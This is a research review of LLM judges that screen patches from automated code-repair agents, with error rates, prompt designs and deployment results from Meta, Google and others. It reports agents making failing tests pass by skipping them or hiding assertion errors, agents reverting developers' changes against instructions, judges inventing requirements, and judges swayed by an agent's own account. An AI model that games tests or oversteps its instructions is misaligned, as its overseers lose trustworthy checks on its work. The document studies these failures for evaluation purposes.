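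*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* describes Meta's repair agent. When a test fails in code that engineers have merged, a rule-based program gathers the error messages and passes them to the agent, which searches the code, edits it and reruns the test. Once the test passes, a judge reads the patch without a bug-specific rubric. If the judge accepts the patch, a wider set of tests runs, and then an engineer reviews it.

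The judge is a fairly small Llama model that Meta tuned for its own code. Its prompt contains ten examples of patches that engineers would accept and ten that they would reject. It gives a reason and then a verdict, and the system discards the patches it rejects. The judge was meant to stop patches that make the test pass in a way engineers dislike, such as by using an outdated library.

Engineers labelled 244 of the agent's patches, 57 as acceptable and 187 as unacceptable. The judge's results were as follows:

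| Patch | Let through | Vetoed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 46 | 11 | 57 |
| Unacceptable | 115 | 72 | 187 |
| Total | 161 | 83 | 244 |

The judge vetoed 83 patches and was right about 72 of them, so its precision on unacceptable patches was 0.867. It caught 72 of the 187 unacceptable patches, a recall of 0.385, and missed the other 61%. It also wrongly rejected 19% of acceptable patches. The paper's results table lists the precision and recall figures in the row for acceptable patches, but the counts in the text show that they belong to the unacceptable ones.

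The judge's veto precision was 87%, but a judge that vetoed at random would have reached 77%, because 77% of the patches were unacceptable. The veto raised the share of acceptable patches only from 23% to 29%. Meta chose this balance because it wanted the judge's rejections to be reliable, and an engineer would read whatever got through. The same judge would be much less useful in a system that merged accepted patches automatically.

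From February to April 2025, the agent published 1,589 patches that had passed every check. Engineers reviewed 1,285 of them and merged 405, which is 25.5% of those published and 31.5% of those reviewed. Meta's researchers take this as a sign that the checks and the judge were catching poor patches, but they give no merge rate for the agent without its judge, so the judge's contribution is unknown.

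The merge rate is also a poor measure of correctness. In 47 of 100 sampled comments, engineers either said that the test had already been fixed or raised related problems such as unreliable tests. In another 19, they said a partly correct patch had been useful because it showed where the error was or gave them something to build on. A veto would have discarded those patches. Where a person reads every patch anyway, accepting a faulty one does less harm than it first seems to, and sometimes helps a little.

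### Declining a bug and rejecting a patch

A team can also save its reviewers' time by not attempting bugs that the agent is unlikely to fix. In *Abstain and Validate*, a study at Google, Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested this step and a judge, first separately and then together. The agent made 20 attempts at each of 174 bugs that people had reported. Only 11% of the attempts succeeded, meaning that they passed a hidden test that reproduced the bug.

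In the early step, which the researchers call "bug abstention", a small model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads the bug report and predicts whether the agent will succeed. It uses five guidelines, which cover, for example, whether the report describes a clear problem, points to the relevant code and suggests a small fix. If the model puts the probability of success below 0.5, the agent does not start. The term does not refer to a judge that gives no verdict on a patch.

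The later step, patch validation, has three parts:

1. Mechanical checks remove patches that break the build or fail the existing tests closest to the changed files, along with attempts whose last test run failed.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the bug report and the original version of the files that the patch edits, and writes a "fix specification". This is a rubric written without knowledge of the official fix, and nobody corrects it.
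3. In another call, the model reads the report, the patch, the agent's test results and the specification, and decides whether the patch fixes the bug. A program calculates a confidence score from the probabilities that the model gave to the words of its answer.

The system can accept every patch that gets a yes, or only those with the highest scores. The next table gives the average success rate of the remaining patches across all bugs that still had at least one.

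| Filter on patches | All 174 bugs attempted | Unpromising bugs declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 21% |
| Build and existing tests | 14% | – |
| Judge's yes or no | 16% | 29% (33 bugs left) |
| Top quarter of scores | 21% | 35% (25 bugs left) |
| Top tenth of scores | 29% | 53% (12 bugs left) |

Even without a judge, declining to attempt some bugs almost doubled the success rate. The judge's plain verdict raised the success rate by two percentage points over the build and tests alone, and only its strictest setting doubled it. Declining bugs and using the judge together produced a 53% success rate, but on only 12 bugs.

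The plain verdict was better than those two points suggest. Across all the patches that reached it, the judge rejected 24% of the successful ones and accepted 42% of the unsuccessful ones, which raised the successful share from 19% to 30%. (The main text of the paper gives the second error rate as 28%, apparently because it also counts unsuccessful patches that the mechanical checks had removed.) The average over bugs moved less, probably because a bug with no successful patches stays in that average if the judge accepts even one of them, which is usually the case with up to 20 patches per bug. Declining the bug removes all of its patches, which would explain why the two steps work so well together. Cambronero and colleagues suggest another reason, that a plausible patch may lead the judge to expect success on a bug that the report alone shows is unlikely to be fixed.

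Both steps lose successful fixes. The agent fixed 47 of the 174 bugs at least once in 20 attempts, and the published rates imply that only 17 of those 47 passed the early step. Averaged over bugs, a successful patch had a 54% chance of passing the judge's plain verdict, 36% with the top-quarter cutoff and 16% with the top-tenth cutoff. Cambronero and colleagues accept this loss because they aimed to spare developers from reading bad patches, not to fix as many bugs as possible.

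The specification seems to have mattered a great deal. A version of the judge without one approved almost everything, including 93% of the unsuccessful patches. But that version also read the agent's full record of its work instead of only the patch and test results. This may explain part of the difference, since an agent's own account can sway a judge, as Jain and colleagues found with their trained model.

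An uncorrected specification can mislead the judge too. One bug reporter asked for numbers without a decimal point in a particular situation. The agent changed a constant, which removed the decimal point everywhere. The specification named the right function but did not limit the change to that situation, so the judge accepted the patch even at its strictest setting. A developer correcting the specification might have noticed the missing condition, although developers in Shi and colleagues' study deleted material from far more drafts than they added material to.

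The patches in these experiments had passed existing tests, but none that checked for the bug itself. Many of the faulty ones did not fix it, and the judge was substituting for a missing test. Cambronero and colleagues also tried the judge on 50 sanitizer bugs, where every patch first had to pass a test that reproduced the error. People then compared the remaining patches with the official fix. On average, 50% were acceptable without a judge, and 62% with the top-tenth cutoff. But a developer who looked at four passing patches had a 74% chance of finding an acceptable one without the judge, and a lower chance with the judge at any setting.

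The judge did not meaningfully improve results for data races and uninitialised variables, which made up 30 of those 50 bugs. The researchers suspect that a good reproduction test removes the easy cases and leaves patches that are hard to tell apart. For example, a patch can stop a data race by adding a lock but still be unwelcome because the lock makes other threads wait too long. This is consistent with the caveat to the arithmetic above, that a judge's miss rate may be higher on code that has already passed a demanding test.

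Results were better on 198 Java bugs in which the program used an object that did not exist. Developers or the researchers decided whether each patch was acceptable. The top-tenth cutoff raised the share of acceptable patches from 38% to 62%, while the plain verdict again made little difference.

### Deployments in 2026

FlowAgent, the largest deployment with published outcomes, has no judge, so it is a useful comparison. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes how it repairs failing tests at Google while a developer is still working on a change. It may edit the program or the tests. After a final test run, it posts the fix next to the error message, and the developer decides whether to apply it.

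Three experienced developers examined the system's fixes for 195 failures and found 131 correct (67%). The other 64 were wrong or not quite right. After the launch in October 2025, the system posted fixes on 295,508 changes. Developers opened the fix on 65,069 of these and applied it on 28,554, or 44% of those they opened and 10% of those posted. They never opened most of the unused fixes. Some fixes came too late, and a few developers said in interviews that they had typed in a similar fix by hand.

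Some of the fixes made a test pass by disabling it. One marked the test to be skipped, and another wrapped the test's assertion in code that hides the error when the assertion fails. Other fixes undid the developer's own change, which the agent's instructions forbade and developers found annoying enough to joke about. Ziftci and colleagues are now adding a step that checks whether a fix removes tests or reverts the change before anyone sees the fix. A team could automate part of this check, since a skipped test is easy to detect, but finding a hidden error takes some reading.

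A judge suits this job because the question is narrow, and a judge with only one permitted ground for rejection has fewer opportunities to invent requirements. In *Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs* (2026), a judge built on GPT-5.4 compares a model's repair of an outdated test with the developers' version and decides only whether the repair has weakened the test.

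Google's security agent CodeMender gives its judge a similarly limited task. The judge checks whether a changed function still does what it did before, and if it finds a difference, the agent revises the patch (Google DeepMind, 2025). In July 2026, Kilian and Ingram (2026) announced in *From Finding to Fixing* that CodeMender would write patches for memory errors in open-source C and C++ projects that use OSS-Fuzz, Google's free bug-finding service. Each patch must compile, stop the crash and pass the project's functional tests, and during the trial period a Google engineer reads it before the maintainers do. This review suggests that Google, despite years of experience with such judges, does not yet trust the automatic checks alone. The announcement gives neither a merge rate for the patches nor an error rate for the judge.

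### What counted as a valid patch

The three studies that report a judge's errors used different definitions of a good patch, and their patches had passed different checks.

| | Shi and colleagues | Meta | Cambronero and colleagues (reported bugs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patch was good if | It met a corrected rubric | Engineers found it acceptable | It passed a hidden test |
| Checks before the judge | A test that reproduced the bug | In production, the test that had failed | The build and existing tests |
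| Faulty share | 62% | 77% | 81% |
| False rejections (*r*) | 7% | 19% | 24% |
| Missed faults (*m*) | 31% | 61% | 42% |
| Veto precision | 94% | 87% | 91% |

The veto precisions are close together mainly because the shares of faulty patches are so high. If each share were 11%, as Wang and colleagues estimated for SWE-bench Verified, the precisions would be about 56%, 20% and 23%.

Google's rubric judge has the lowest error rates, but it had the most help, since its rubrics drew on the official fix and a developer corrected them. The judge in *Abstain and Validate* used only what a team would have before anyone fixed the bug, so its 24% and 42% are probably closer to what a team would see with a model of that generation. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama model are well behind current models, which may do better. A rubric drafted from the issue alone, as in one of the prompts in *Agentic Rubrics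 as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), might narrow the gap if a developer corrected it.

The definition of a good patch can change these figures as much as the judge does. In Google's larger run, about 133 of the 219 rejections were for breaches of the rubric. Suppose those 133 patches all worked and the other 86 were faulty. All 219 vetoes would be right if the team wanted patches that followed its rubric, but only 86 would be right if it just wanted patches that worked, for a veto precision of 39%. The true figure is probably between 39% and 100%, because some patches that breached the rubric may also have been broken.

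Meta's labels have the same problem, since engineers could call a working patch unacceptable because of its style. The hidden tests in *Abstain and Validate* do not depend on taste, but they can catch only faults in the behaviour they check. If a patch fixed the reported bug but broke something else, it would probably pass the hidden test, and a judge's decision to reject it for the damage would be counted as a false rejection.

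## Why judges reject correct code, and what reduces it

False rejection is easier to study with short programming exercises than with repair patches, because the requirement fits in a paragraph and a researcher can check each program against it. Jin and Chen found that judges rejected many correct solutions to such exercises, and rejected even more when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix.

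### Asking for more than a verdict

Jin and Chen tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with prompts of three lengths. The tasks came from three sets of exercises (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs), and each task had a correct and a buggy program.

With each model and each set of exercises weighted equally, the judges rejected an average of 41.9% of correct programs under the shortest prompt, which asked only for YES or NO. They rejected 51.0% when they also had to explain their answer, and 60.7% when they had to supply a fix as well. The share of buggy programs they accepted fell from 11.5% to 7.9%. GPT-4o changed the most. On MBPP, it rejected 184 correct programs under the shortest prompt and 451 under the longest, while the number of buggy programs it accepted fell from 19 to almost none.

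Asking for an explanation makes the verdict worse, but these prompts asked for the verdict first, so the written explanation came too late to affect it. The request itself changed the model's task. Farrag suggests that one possible cause is assistants' tendency to agree with the premise of a request, since a request for a fix implies that something is broken.

### A replication with current models

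Farrag repeated the study in November 2026 with six current models from six companies, most of them small and fast. Farrag reused the same programs, dropped those with doubtful labels, and added Java versions of the HumanEval tasks, for a total of 424 correct and 612 buggy programs. The table shows the share of correct programs that each judge rejected.

| Judge | Verdict only | With explanation and fix |
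|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.8% | 27.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.8% | 18.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 10.1% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.3% | 14.6% |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 7.6% | 11.7% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 1.9% | 5.2% |
| All six | 10.6% | 16.0% |

All six judges became stricter under the longer prompt, by an average of 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 4.0 to 6.7). On correct programs, 158 verdicts changed from YES to NO and only 22 changed the other way, so random variation between answers does not explain the shift. The longer prompt made the judges reject more correct code but catch almost no more buggy code, since they accepted about 1% of buggy programs under either prompt.

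Stronger models rejected fewer correct programs. Under the longest prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8%, about a fifth of the smaller Claude model's rate, and Qwen 3.7 Plus rejected 9.4%, about half the smaller Qwen model's rate. Asking for an explanation and a fix raised the stronger models' false-rejection rates by only about two percentage points.

The longer prompt does produce explanations and fixes that a developer can use. In one QuixBugs exercise, a function for the greatest common divisor kept calling itself with the same two numbers forever. Claude Haiku 5.5 traced the calls for 35 and 21, showed where they began to repeat, and supplied a fix that worked. When judges correctly rejected a buggy program, 99.5% of their explanations identified the planted bug, according to other models that checked them, and 93.1% of their fixes passed the task's tests.

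Fixes for correct code were more harmful. Of the 121 fixes proposed for programs that still counted as correct after all of Farrag's checks, 35 (29%) failed the tests or did not run. An agent that automatically applies a judge's suggestions could therefore damage good code, although the tests would catch the failures that Farrag counted.

If nobody reads the vetoes, only the verdict is needed, so the shortest prompt is the better choice. If a developer reviews each veto, the explanation may be worth a few more false rejections. A project could also ask for the verdict alone and request a diagnosis in a separate call after a NO. Farrag mentions this option but did not test it.

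### Correct programs that were not correct

The rates in the table still overstate how often the judges were wrong, because many of the programs labelled correct had real faults. Farrag found these faults in two stages.

In the first, Farrag ran every program against the strongest public tests for its task. Seventeen HumanEval programs and eight MBPP programs labelled correct failed these tests, so the MBPP assertions that the original code never called were only part of the problem. The 533 MBPP pairs also covered only 91 different requirements, so each correct program appeared about six times on average, and the eight faulty ones appeared 46 times in total.

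Some of the programs labelled buggy may have been correct. Of 528 distinct buggy MBPP programs, 277 did not compile, mostly because of bad indentation, which the prompt told judges to ignore. With the indentation restored, 28 of them were identical to a program with no known fault. A judge that followed its instructions and accepted one of these would have been marked wrong. Farrag removed the doubtful programs and calculated the 10.6% and 16.0% from the rest.

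In the second stage, Farrag looked for inputs on which the remaining "correct" programs broke their written requirements. This search included all 135 that at least one judge had rejected under the longest prompt. One MBPP task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, the supposedly correct program returns 6, but 6 factorial is 720, which is not divisible by 7. The task's own example is wrong too. Many of the faulty Java programs failed in ways specific to Java, such as integer overflow.

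In total, 79 of the 424 programs were defective. With these removed and a few wrongly excluded programs restored, the false rejection rate falls to 3.7% when the judge gives only a verdict and 5.9% when it also gives an explanation and a fix.

| Judges and labels | Verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
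| Farrag's models, after the first stage | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's models, after the second stage | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The last row depends on some judgement calls. Twenty-nine of the defective programs fail only at a numeric limit, and counting them as correct would change the rates to 5.0% and 8.7%. Farrag also searched for defects mainly among rejected programs, so some faulty programs that every judge accepted probably still count as correct, which would make the rates slightly too low. The set also includes programs with ambiguous requirements, and rejecting one of those is not clearly a mistake.

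Wrong labels can't explain most of the older result. Jin and Chen's judges rejected 61% of the programs labelled correct, but only 19% of the programs that survived the first stage were defective. The largest drop in the table is between the first two rows, where the labels are the same but the models are newer. Settings such as the system prompt and sampling also changed, so Farrag cannot attribute the whole drop to the models. Still, the older judges were too strict, and asking for a fix made them stricter. The longest prompt multiplied rejections by 1.45 in the original study and by 1.37 in the replication under the same scoring, so the relative effect has barely changed.

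Wrong labels distort the results of good judges the most. They could account for only a minority of the rejections in the original study, but they account for nearly two thirds of the 16.0%. Showing that a current judge is too strict therefore requires checking the programs it rejected. If 10% of programs were buggy, about 41% of a veto's rejections under the longest prompt would be right according to the first-stage labels, and 65% according to the final ones.

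These are still easy conditions. The functions are short and need no knowledge of a larger project, and most of the bugs were planted in otherwise working code. A judge can misread much more in a patch to a large program. Li's judge, for example, rejected 22% of the SWE-bench patches that had passed their tests.

### From 2% to 59% across models

Planted bugs seem easier to spot than natural ones. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared the two in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Twelve judges each read 42 designs containing a mistake made by a language model, and versions of the same designs with one small planted change. Over 504 readings of each kind, they missed the natural bug 28 times and the planted bug 9 times. False rejection rates were similar (22% and 21%), as expected, since the correct designs were the same.

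Mahmud's main test had 114 pairs of correct and buggy modules, most of them from model-written code. The judge saw the specification and one module but could not run anything. The share of correct modules rejected ranged from 2% to 59%.

| Judge | Correct modules rejected | Buggy modules accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% | 0.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.4% | 2.6% |
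| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 1.8% |

Eleven of the twelve judges accepted at most 3.5% of buggy modules, so a team comparing them only on bugs caught would see little difference between a good judge and one that rejects more than half of correct code. But all the buggy modules had failed their tests, so the right-hand column does not show how many bugs each judge would miss in modules that pass their tests.

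Larger models don't always reject less correct code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected more correct modules than the smaller but newer Claude Haiku 5.5. *CodeJudgeBench (2026)* compared 26 judges and found that fairly small models that reason before answering sometimes beat much larger ones that don't. A judge's rate of rejecting correct code can also vary with the kind of code. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected only two of 114 hardware modules but 10.8% of the correct programs in Farrag's first-stage set, though bad labels explain part of that gap.

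### What the judges get wrong

In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi and colleagues read a sample of 15 wrongful rejections from each of eight models and recorded the reasons. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the best, GPT-4-turbo, rejected 28% of correct Java functions and 54% of correct Python ones. The proportions may have changed, but newer studies find the same kinds of mistake.

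The most common cause, in 33% of cases, was an imagined fault. The judge criticised a statement that was not in the code, or complained that a feature was missing when it was there. For example, a judge would make this mistake if it said that Candidate B, the correct shop function with two sorts, never uses the order number, although the function's first line sorts by it.

Another 19% came from misreading code that was there. A hasty reader of Candidate B makes this kind of mistake by assuming that the second sort undoes the first. In one of Mahmud's examples, a judge rejected a correct module because it misapplied Verilog's rules for how many bits an expression has.

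Crupi and colleagues also tested how well the judges understood code they had accepted. They rewrote 332 correct functions that both GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo had approved, without changing the functions' behaviour, for example by turning one kind of loop into another. GPT-4-turbo then rejected 21% of the rewritten Java functions and 36% of the Python ones. *CodeJudgeBench* found that variable names and misleading comments still affected the verdicts of all its judges.

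Missing context was a less frequent cause. Some judges objected to calls to functions whose definitions they had not been shown, even functions in Java's standard library. If Candidate B called a helper function defined in another file, a judge that saw only Candidate B might reject it as code that cannot run. Supplying the other file should help in such cases. The judges did no better overall on functions that needed nothing outside the standard library, so missing context cannot have been the main problem in that study. It probably matters more for patches to large projects.

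Judges also invent requirements, as in the complaint that Candidate B doesn't handle a negative number of orders. In Crupi and colleagues' sample, some judges rejected correct code for being slow. Mahmud found judges that demanded a particular way of resetting a circuit, or objected to features that are legal in a newer version of the language. Rubrics can introduce such demands too. In Shi and colleagues' study, having developers correct the rubrics reduced false rejections from about a third to 7%.

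Jin and Chen sorted a much larger set of 4,190 rejections by the reason the judge gave:

| Judge's complaint | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| The logic is wrong or a step is missing | 48.2% |
| The code breaks a rule that the requirement does not contain | 14.1% |
| The code goes wrong at a boundary, such as using "less than" for "at most" | 13.2% |
| The code breaks a rule that the judge has misread | 11.7% |
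| Anything else, including style and speed | 12.8% |

Telling a judge to ignore style would therefore have prevented few of these rejections. Most were based on claims about what the code does, which someone can check by running it. Jin and Chen note that complaints about the logic often came without an input that would show the error. They also assumed that every rejected program was correct, so some of the complaints in the table were probably justified.

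### Reasoning before the verdict

A judge that gives its verdict first may then write an explanation that shows the verdict is wrong. Mahmud's standard prompt asked for a verdict and then a short reason, and in 15 answers the reason contradicted the verdict. One judge marked a module correct, then wrote that it computed the exact opposite of the specified function. Jin and Chen found the reverse error in 93% of GPT-4o's 61 self-contradictory answers, where it rejected code that its explanation described as correct.

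On the three models with the most room to improve, Mahmud tried having the judge give its reason before its verdict, telling it to trace the circuit's signals step by step, and doing both. Each cell below gives the share of correct modules rejected, followed by the share of buggy modules accepted.

| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, then short reason | 58.8% / 1.8% | 53.5% / 2.6% | 38.6% / 3.5% |
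| Verdict, then step-by-step trace | 61.4% / 3.5% | 58.8% / 3.5% | 34.2% / 1.8% |
| Short reason, then verdict | 33.3% / 10.5% | 23.7% / 13.2% | 27.2% / 2.6% |
| Step-by-step trace, then verdict | 19.3% / 8.8% | 18.4% / 14.0% | 15.8% / 3.5% |

Putting the reason before the verdict reduced false rejections for all three models, even when the reason was short. Asking for a detailed trace after the verdict had little effect, and slightly increased false rejections for two of the models. Putting a detailed trace before the verdict cut false rejections by more than half for all three. GPT-4.1 and its smaller version also accepted several times as many buggy modules as before, so part of their improvement came from being more lenient. Gemma improved without a similar increase in accepted buggy modules.

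Models that already reasoned at length changed little. With extended thinking on, Claude Haiku 5.5 went from two false rejections to three, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from six to four, differences too small to mean much. Order doesn't explain the whole effect of asking for a fix either, since Claude Haiku 5.5 still rejected many more correct programs under the longest prompt when Farrag ran it at a high reasoning setting.

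Asking the same judge several times is less useful. Mahmud took the majority of five answers from each of three models, and none of the models became more accurate, because all five answers agreed on about 94% of modules. Asking again only after a rejection may help a little. Farrag happened to have a second answer in 167 cases where the judge had rejected a program labelled correct, and 28 of those second answers were acceptances.

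Two different models are more likely to make different mistakes. Alone, Claude Haiku 5.5 wrongly rejected two of Mahmud's 114 correct modules and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly rejected six. A rule that required both to object would have vetoed only one correct module. It would have let through four buggy modules, the same number as Claude Haiku 5.5 alone, compared with one for Gemini alone.

### Showing the judge test results

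Many false rejections rest on a wrong claim about what the code does, so it seems natural to show the judge what happened when the code ran. Farrag ran the code on the examples printed in each requirement and showed the judge the results.

False rejection under the longest prompt fell by only 1.5 percentage points, with an interval from 0.4 to 2.7. The results changed 96 rejections of correct programs into acceptances, but also 57 acceptances into rejections. With the final labels, the reduction was 0.4 points, which could be due to chance. Acceptance of buggy programs fell by half a point. One likely reason for the small effect is that judges tend to object to cases that the printed examples don't cover. For example, correct results for 2 and 0 don't show whether a function handles negative numbers.

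Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) report a far larger effect in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*. They gave six judges 122 patches written by a GPT-5.4 agent, 90 of them defective. In one version, the judge received an organised summary with the changed code, the requirements and a list of things that might be missing, none of which anyone had checked. In the other, it also received the results of the benchmark's official tests.

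| Judge | Acceptable patches rejected: summary only | Acceptable patches rejected: with official results | Defective patches rejected: summary only | Defective patches rejected: with official results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 0% | 70% | 98% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 66% | 9% | 69% | 96% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 44% | 47% | 43% | 91% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 41% | 0% | 51% | 100% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19% | 0% | 28% | 90% |
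| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 0% | 69% | 100% |

Five of the six judges improved on both counts, and two made no mistakes. But the same official tests had decided which patches counted as defective, so a judge could get a perfect score by repeating the result it had been shown. Guo and colleagues therefore present these figures as an upper limit on what good evidence could achieve. Even with this evidence, small models sometimes wrote that the tests had failed when the results showed they had passed. The researchers recommend letting a program act on a clear test result instead of asking a small model to interpret it.

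Zhan and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in *How Reliable Is LLM-as-Judge for Patch Correctness Assessment?* (2026). According to Farrag, they told two judges that all tests had passed, and this had no significant effect on the judges' verdicts.

The two findings are compatible because the judges received different information. Guo and colleagues gave their judges results that varied between patches and distinguished correct patches from faulty ones. A statement that all tests passed is true of both correct patches and faulty ones that the tests missed, so it can't help a judge tell them apart. At most, it could make the judge more lenient towards both.

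Under a veto rule, every candidate that reaches the judge has passed its required tests. A team that adds this fact to the prompt is recreating the situation that Zhan and colleagues studied, so it shouldn't expect the improvement that Guo and colleagues measured. A test result can help the judge only if it comes from running the candidate on inputs that the required tests don't cover.

Guo and colleagues tried to supply such evidence without the official tests. Their system first rejected empty patches and patches that introduced errors a code-checking tool could detect. A language model then wrote a test from the issue and the patch, and the system used the test only if it failed on the old code because the requested behaviour was missing. Llama 3.1 8B judged the remaining patches. In a trial on 121 patches, the system rejected 76% of the defective ones but also 66% of the acceptable ones.

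The small judge, which was the last step, made 19 of the 21 false rejections. The mechanical checks settled only 36 of the 121 cases, and the generated tests were not very informative. Of the patches that failed a generated test, 82% were defective, compared with 74% of all patches. Of those that passed one, 30% were acceptable, compared with 26% overall.

### Running the judge's own fix

A judge that supplies corrected code also supplies a way to check its objection. If the correction behaves exactly like the original program, there was probably nothing to correct. Jin and Chen built a "fix-guided verification filter" on this idea. It acts only when the judge says NO and offers a fix:

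1. A language model writes extra inputs that fit the requirement.
2. A program runs both the original code and the fix on the task's tests and on the extra inputs.
3. The filter compares the results and decides whether the rejection stands.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Both pass and give the same outputs | Drop the rejection |
| The original passes and the fix fails | Drop the rejection |
| The original fails and the fix passes | Keep the rejection |
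| Both fail | Use only the task's own tests and ask the judge again, up to twice; if that settles nothing, keep the rejection |

In Farrag's rerun of the filter, a rejection also stood if both programs ran but gave different outputs on an extra input.

Suppose the judge rejects Candidate B over negative numbers, which the requirement doesn't mention, and offers a version that returns an empty list for them. If the extra inputs contain no negative numbers, both versions return the same orders and the filter drops the rejection. If the model that writes the inputs includes −1, the outputs differ and the filter keeps the false rejection.

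Candidate A ignores the rule for orders with the same date, and the judge's fix adds it. An extra input with two orders from the same day shows the difference, so the filter keeps this correct veto. If no extra input contains such a pair, the two programs produce the same output, and the filter drops the veto and accepts the faulty candidate. The filter therefore depends on inputs that cover unusual cases without going beyond the requirement.

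In the original study, the filter reduced false rejection from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. Farrag's judges started from a much lower rate, which the filter reduced from 12.5% to 8.6% on the Python programs. The filter dropped 62 of 195 rejections of programs labelled correct. In 39 of these cases, the fix produced the same results as the original program on all the inputs, and in 23 it failed where the original worked.

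Many of the rejections that the filter kept were justified. In 82 cases the fix and the original gave different outputs on some input. Farrag found that the requirement allowed that input in 64 of these cases, and that it supported the fix in 57 and the original in only 2. The filter had therefore found more faulty programs that were mislabeled as correct. It dropped 30 of the 58 rejections of programs that Farrag did not later find defective.

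The filter also dropped 11 correct rejections, which raised the share of buggy programs accepted from 0.8% to 1.2%. At these rates, a project with 900 correct and 100 buggy programs would reject about 35 fewer correct programs and accept less than one additional buggy one. The trade-off would probably be less favourable under a veto rule. The extra inputs may also miss bugs that a project's tests missed, whereas ordinary tests catch most of the bugs in this experiment.

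The filter can only cancel a veto, so all accepted code has still passed its tests. It doesn't need secret tests either. Farrag got almost the same result, 8.6%, when both the tests and the model writing the inputs used only the examples printed in the requirement. Suitable inputs are harder to write for some programs than others, though. The generated inputs for several QuixBugs exercises on graphs had the wrong format, and at least five rejections were cancelled because of meaningless runs. This problem would be more common with patches to large projects, whose inputs may include a database or a whole website.

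A judge that can run code may still not test the program it was given. Farrag gave OpenAI's Codex agent, using GPT-6.2 Astra, the HumanEval programs and permission to run Python. It accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct (18%). It ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, and in 168 of those it replaced the submitted program with its own fix and ran only the fix. A successful run of the fix did not show that the original was broken.

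Jin and Chen suggest making the judge name the part of the requirement the code breaks and give an input that shows the failure. A program can then run the submitted code on that input. If the code returns the value the judge said it wouldn't, the objection is wrong and the veto can be dropped. If the code returns something else, a developer only has to check one expected value against the requirement.

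## Missed faults and the effect of stronger coding agents

A judge that seldom rejects correct code can still let a lot of faulty code through. Li found that judges accept more failed patches when the patches come from stronger coding agents. A judge that works well now may therefore miss more faults as coding agents improve.

### Failed patches from 35 agents

Li collected public results on 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks from 35 versions of mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold that people have run with many models. The weakest version resolved 20% of the tasks and the strongest 78%. Three judges read nearly all the patches, 8,743 in total. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped responding partway through, so Li left it out of the main results.

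| Judge | Failed patches accepted (median agent) | Range across agents | Passing patches rejected (median agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% to 95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% to 90.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0% to 69.0% | 22.2% |

For a typical agent, two of the three judges accepted about two thirds of the patches that had failed their tests. The third, GPT-6 Sol, accepted fewer patches, both failing and passing. In Farrag's much easier exercises, judges accepted about 1% of buggy programs.

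These acceptance rates are useful mainly because they come from 35 agents working on the same tasks, so they can show how a judge's errors vary with the agent. They are not *m*, because the patches had failed their tests.

### Comparing agents on the same task

The range in the table could be misleading on its own, because a strong agent fails mostly on hard tasks, while a weak agent also fails on easy ones. If judges find it harder to recognise bad patches for hard tasks, they will accept a larger share of the strong agent's failures, even if both agents would write equally convincing patches for the same task.

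Li therefore compared only patches for the same issue with the same test result. Suppose six agents fail on one issue, and a judge accepts agent A's patch and two of the other five. The judge accepted 100% of A's failed patches and 40% of the others', a difference of 60 percentage points. Averaging this difference over all the issues A failed shows whether the judge accepts A's failed patches more often than other agents' failed patches on the same issues.

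The judges were more lenient towards the agents that resolved more tasks. The rank correlation between an agent's resolve rate and this average difference was 0.83 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.76 for GPT-5 mini and 0.87 for GPT-6 Sol, where 1 means that the two rankings match exactly and 0 means that they are unrelated. On this measure, judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 points more often than those from the weaker half. They also accepted more of the stronger agents' correct patches, but that increase was smaller, so they were worse at telling the stronger agents' correct patches from their faulty ones.

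To check whether the method itself produced this pattern, Li shuffled the verdicts among agents within each issue and test result. Across 200 shuffles, the correlation averaged close to zero and never came near 0.82.

A follow-up used eight configurations of OpenHands, a different scaffold, with the same judges and the same 250 issues. The mean correlation was 0.94, and it stayed above 0.91 when Li left out any one configuration. Of the 40,320 ways to order eight agents, only four give a correlation at least that far from zero.

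This is only an association. Stronger agents tend to use newer models and larger budgets, and they may write patches in a different style, so any of these could explain the judges' leniency. Li also designed the follow-up after seeing the first results and reused the same issues, so it shows that the pattern extends to another scaffold but doesn't test whether it extends to other tasks.

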